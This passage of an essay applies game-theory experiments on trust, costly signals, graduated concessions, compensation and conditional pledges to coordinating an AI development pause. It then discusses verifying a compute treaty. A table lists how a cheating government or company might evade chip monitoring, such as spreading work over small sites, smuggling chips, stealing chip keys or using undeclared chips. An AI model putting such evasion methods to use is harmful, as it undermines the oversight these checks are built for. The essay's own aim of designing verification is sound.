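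The experimenters then raised the bonus in 38 of these failing firms. Ten rounds later, all four players were working the full 40 hours in 15 of the firms, but in 11 at least one player was still working none. The size of the rise made surprisingly little difference. The largest rise lowered the confidence a player needed in each colleague to about 71 per cent (the working paper gives 76, which doesn't match its own payoffs), and the smallest lowered it only to about 85. Full recovery occurred in 7 of the 24 firms with the largest bonus and 8 of the 14 with a smaller one. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise worked mainly as a signal to start that everyone saw at once. Restarting the game without a higher bonus produced only a brief burst of effort.

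Firms did better when more of their players immediately raised their effort by at least 20 hours, though the statistical evidence for this is borderline. The number who raised their effort by any amount made no clear difference. This pattern fits Sabien's warning about half-hearted attempts. Seeing what each colleague had done also helped. Groups recovered much less often in a related experiment that showed players only the lowest figure.

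Some firms still cooperated after the extra money ended. Of the ten firms that went back to the original bonus, eight had been cooperating at least a little, and four of those eight kept up or regained their level of cooperation. Players in van Huyck's game, by contrast, had gone back to low effort after a period when high effort carried no risk. People may learn more about one another when cooperating carries a small risk than when it carries none.

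This result is more relevant to the early stages of cooperation on AI, when governments could still recover from a failure. A firm in this game could fail and try again in the next round, but a government that loses a race to superintelligence may not get another chance.

### Signals that a cheat would not send

A costly signal is an act that a trustworthy party can bear to take but that an untrustworthy one would lose too much by faking. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such signals can work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They usually should be, because both kinds suffer if exploited, but only an untrustworthy player also gives up a chance to exploit the other.

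In Kydd's model, two players meet twice. Each is either peaceful, with the preferences of a stag hunter, or hostile, with those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which the other is. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate it with these payoffs for the second meeting:

- Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a peaceful player and 1 to a hostile one.
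- Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 to a peaceful player and 2 to a hostile one.
- A player whom the other exploits loses 1.
- Mutual defection is worth 0.

The first meeting has the same payoffs, multiplied by a number that sets how much the meeting matters. Suppose each player thinks there is a one in four chance that the other is peaceful. Each expects peaceful players to cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones to defect, and treats that move as proof of which type the other is. The average total payoffs over both meetings are then as follows.

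| Importance of first meeting (second = 1) | Peaceful player who starts by cooperating | Peaceful player who starts by defecting | Hostile player who starts by cooperating | Hostile player who starts by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

If the first meeting is trivial, hostile players also cooperate, to set up a bigger betrayal, so cooperating doesn't show that a player is peaceful. If the meeting is too important, peaceful players don't dare cooperate. When its importance is between 0.5 and 1, only peaceful players cooperate, so two of them can recognise each other. If each player thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is peaceful, this range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25. Some workable size exists however low trust is, but the players have to find it.

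Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, and found that it predicted the direction of the effects correctly but overestimated how much people would cooperate. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most when the first meeting was moderately important. Even in the best conditions, only 54 per cent of these pairs cooperated at the second meeting, whereas the model predicted that all would. Many peaceful players defected at the start when cooperating would have earned them more. These players guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated.

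A signal may also fail to reassure the people who most need reassurance. *The Price of Peace*, by Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), describes two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of Americans who had needed the least reassurance, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988, for example, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. Dulles had dismissed a larger Soviet cut in 1956. But withdrawing forward tank divisions makes it harder to invade, so a government planning an invasion would be reluctant to do it for show.

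Words can sometimes build trust too. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others just by keeping up a cooperative public story. The title suggests this works because a hostile state would have to put a lot of resources into hiding its real policy.

AI companies would have trouble finding a sacrifice large enough to convince rivals that they are sincere. Publishing a safety test would not be enough, because a company bent on winning would gladly do that too. In the model, a rival that thinks a company is 25 per cent likely to be sincere should be convinced only if the company sacrifices at least half the value of what is at stake. If control of superintelligence is at stake, almost nothing a company could do this year is large enough. Signals are better suited to smaller questions, such as whether a company will honour a three-month delay.

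### Small steps, announced in advance

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed reversing the arms race through a series of concessions. *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022) outlines his method, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory move, then makes it unilaterally. If the other side responds in kind, the next move is larger. Osgood also wanted the moves to vary in kind and never be so risky that a hostile response would be a disaster.

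When a government announces the date, size and purpose of a troop withdrawal in advance, the other side can check whether it does what it said. If it does, the other side has some reason to trust its statements. Without an explanation, the government may only be saving money.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested Osgood's method, GRIT, in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. 32 groups and 32 individuals each played against one of four programmed strategies. The GRIT strategy stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated somewhat when the other side exploited it. Another strategy used announcements to deceive. *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* says that a laboratory test found "some efficacy" in Osgood's method. But only about eight groups faced each strategy, and they had far less to lose than countries in a real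 conflict.

In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood (2021) recommends the approach for relations between the United States and Russia, citing its Cold War record. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later.

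The method may not have caused these successes. Kennedy spoke eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and in 1991 Gorbachev was losing control of a country full of nuclear weapons. Each side had reasons to want what it conceded. The 1991 measures also included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all of its commitments.

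An AI company could start by delaying one model for a month, on an announced date, and offer a three-month delay if its competitors matched it. OpenAI and Anthropic took something like the first step in such a series of concessions when they published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, though neither had promised a second step. The method fails if the other side sees each concession as weakness, or if events move too fast for it. Eight steps of three months each take two years, and AI developers may not have that long.

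### Making betrayal less expensive

Sabien suggests that Alexis, the richest hunter, cover the poorer hunters' losses. This would let hunters who doubt the others risk cooperating, without changing anyone's opinion of anyone. He adds that Alexis could give them some supplies in advance. They then wouldn't need to trust Alexis to pay.

*Stand by Me* (Brandts, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) tested something similar. Each group had one strong player, for whom effort was cheap, and three weak players, for whom it was expensive. To go from no effort to full effort, a weak player needed a 64 per cent chance that everyone else would do the same, while the strong player needed only 7 per cent. The strong player could cover part of the others' costs, and a moderate amount of this help brought everyone's threshold to 50 per cent.

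When strong players could change their help every round, groups did slightly worse than with no help. Strong players tended to cut their help just as things began to go well, and a cut did almost three times as much harm as an increase did good. Groups did much better when strong players had to fix the amount for ten rounds and so couldn't easily withdraw their help. Over the last ten rounds, weak players in these groups earned an average of 377 points each, compared with 288 in groups without help, and strong players earned about as much as they would have without helping. These results fit Sabien's warning about half-hearted rescue, although he attributes the harm to hurt feelings and the experimenters attribute it to over-confident helpers.

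Compensation could lower the belief threshold for an AI pause. In the earlier example with a P(doom) of 20 per cent, a side needed to be about 44 per cent sure that its rival would pause. If someone covered half of what it would lose by pausing when its rival didn't, it would need to be only 29 per cent sure. A government could compensate a company that loses customers during a delay. Nobody could credibly promise to compensate a country that loses the race to superintelligence, because the winner might be the only party able to pay.

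### Pledges that wait for others

Conditional pledges also protect people from cooperating alone. A pledge of this kind takes effect only when enough people have signed it, and then it binds everyone who signed. If too few people sign, those who did lose almost nothing, so even someone who expects others to defect can sign.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sabien's employer, used this method in 2025 when it asked people to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 signed up. The company that Lawfare quoted said something similar about a pause, and in January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support one if every other company and country stopped too. To turn these statements of intention into pledges, the speakers would need to name the other parties, define what counts as stopping, and specify who decides whether those parties have stopped.

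It is hard to choose how many developers must sign a pledge before it takes effect. If there are five developers, and each is 80 per cent likely to sign, a pledge that requires all five has a 33 per cent chance of taking effect, and the most reluctant developer can veto it. A pledge that requires only four has a 74 per cent chance, but in more than half of the cases where it takes effect, one developer would be free to carry on and might win the race.

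A conditional pledge also fails if the signatories are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would want the pledge to take effect and then want to break it. The pledge also does nothing by itself about secret cheating.

### Checking conduct instead of motives

Verification makes it less important to know what a rival wants. If a government would catch a violation in time to respond, it can make an agreement even with a rival it considers dishonest, as both sides did with START. Verification fails when a violation is easy to hide or is discovered too late to matter.

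Most proposals for checking an AI agreement concentrate on chips, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of them and few factories can make them. For example, under the institute's draft treaty of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated number used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

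Sixteen such chips, running nonstop at a realistic speed, would need about five years to reach the limit, so anyone who wanted to cheat faster would have to hide many more. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, sixteen chips could do the equivalent work in about two months five years from now. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, though inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than a ban on large data centres.

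| What inspectors would want to know | How they could find out | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellite images and electricity use | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Who owns the chips | Factory and sales records | Smuggle chips, or hide old stock |
| Where a particular chip is | The time it takes to answer a trusted computer | Steal the secret key that identifies the chip |
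| What the chips are computing | Recording some of the work and repeating it elsewhere | Use chips that nobody has declared |
| What researchers have discovered | Interviews and whistleblowers | Keep quiet |

Governments can already do much of what the first two rows describe. Checking a chip's location is also fairly simple, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back.

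Methods for checking what chips compute are less mature. One proposal is to record the data going in and out of a data centre and rerun a random sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If 2 per cent of the declared work broke the rules, a hundred random checks would have an 87 per cent chance of catching some of it, but they would not catch work on undeclared chips. Engineers would also have to prevent inspectors from stealing commercial and military secrets. Nobody has shown that such a system would work against a government determined to defeat it.

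No instrument can verify what a government will do next year, or whether its scientists are keeping a discovery secret. Questioning the people involved might help. "Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate", according to the title of an October 2026 post, and arithmetic supports this for a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose you think a negotiator is equally likely to be honest or lying, and a test identifies each correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the negotiator passes, you should be 80 per cent sure they are honest. That is enough if misplaced trust would do little harm and you need to be only 60 per cent sure. If one betrayal would be fatal and you need to be 99 per cent sure, passing the test shouldn't change your decision.

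### Does asking for proof give offence?

Asking someone to take a lie detector test implies that they may be a liar. According to ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), people often detect lies unconsciously, and become ready to call them out when missing a lie would do more harm than showing distrust. Lie-detection tools may change that balance. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) found that few people choose to use lie-detection algorithms, but that the algorithms greatly increase accusation rates.

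The workers in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment also resented control, and a dispute over chips shows that governments can too. In May 2025, members of the US Congress proposed requiring advanced chips for export to report their location. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold in China contained tracking devices or hidden controls, and Nvidia said they didn't. The proposal would have let Americans check on chips in China without letting the Chinese check anything in return, so the regulators had reason to see it as surveillance.

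The usual argument is that checks don't imply an accusation if everyone agrees to them and is subject to them. Laboratory evidence supports this, since requiring a minimum level of effort reduced effort only when the requirement applied to one side. The START nuclear arms treaty worked this way, with each side's inspectors visiting the other's bases under the same rules. A company can also make it easier for rivals to accept outside evaluators by admitting them itself before asking rivals to do so.

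But even a fair rule may feel like an accusation to people who expect mistreatment. Some of the people the clicker chose at the security checkpoint still blamed the guards. They couldn't see how the clicker worked. If AI inspectors choose sites at random, both governments should be able to check the draw.
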